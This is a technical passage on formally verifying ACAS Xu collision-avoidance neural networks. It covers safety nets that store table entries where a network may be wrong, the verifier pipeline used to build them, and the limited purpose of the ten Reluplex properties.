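Other researchers keep the networks but also store the correct advisory wherever a network might be wrong. Christensen and colleagues call this a safety net and describe an earlier version for ACAS Xu. Its developers divided the states into boxes along the table's grid and used verifiers to check whether the network could disagree with the table anywhere in each box. They first tried DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation method, then used Reluplex and Planet on the boxes it left undecided. If none of the three could prove agreement, the developers added the box's table entries to the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

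That study covered 304,000 boxes, with τ = 0 and both speeds fixed. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases. Boniol and colleagues report that the whole system needs about 65 MB of memory, but Christensen and colleagues report that the networks alone need at least 122 MB.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart by checking every grid point, without a verifier. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units and reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the stored exceptions corrected the rest. For HorizontalCAS, the result was almost a thousand times smaller than the table. But unlike the earlier method, which covers whole boxes, a check at grid points does not cover the states in between unless the system rounds its inputs to the grid.

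The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that a learned model behaves correctly throughout its operating range, which a finite set of tests cannot provide. Supporters of safety nets argue that the table is the specification, so exact agreement with it is complete verification. Exact agreement shows that the network adds no errors of its own, but the table's safety needs separate evidence because a safety net would also reproduce any dangerous entries.

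### What the ten properties were for

Katz and colleagues chose the ten properties to test a solver and to check that the networks gave consistent advice, and did not present them as a safety case for an aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer, who both worked on Reluplex, call the properties "only sanity checks". It is therefore fair to criticise anyone who cites the proofs as evidence that the aircraft is safe, but not to criticise the properties themselves for failing to rule out collisions.

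A sanity check can still reveal a real fault, as the check of property 8 did. Solvers developed for such checks have also helped researchers work on safety itself, in proofs about whole flights and in building safety nets.
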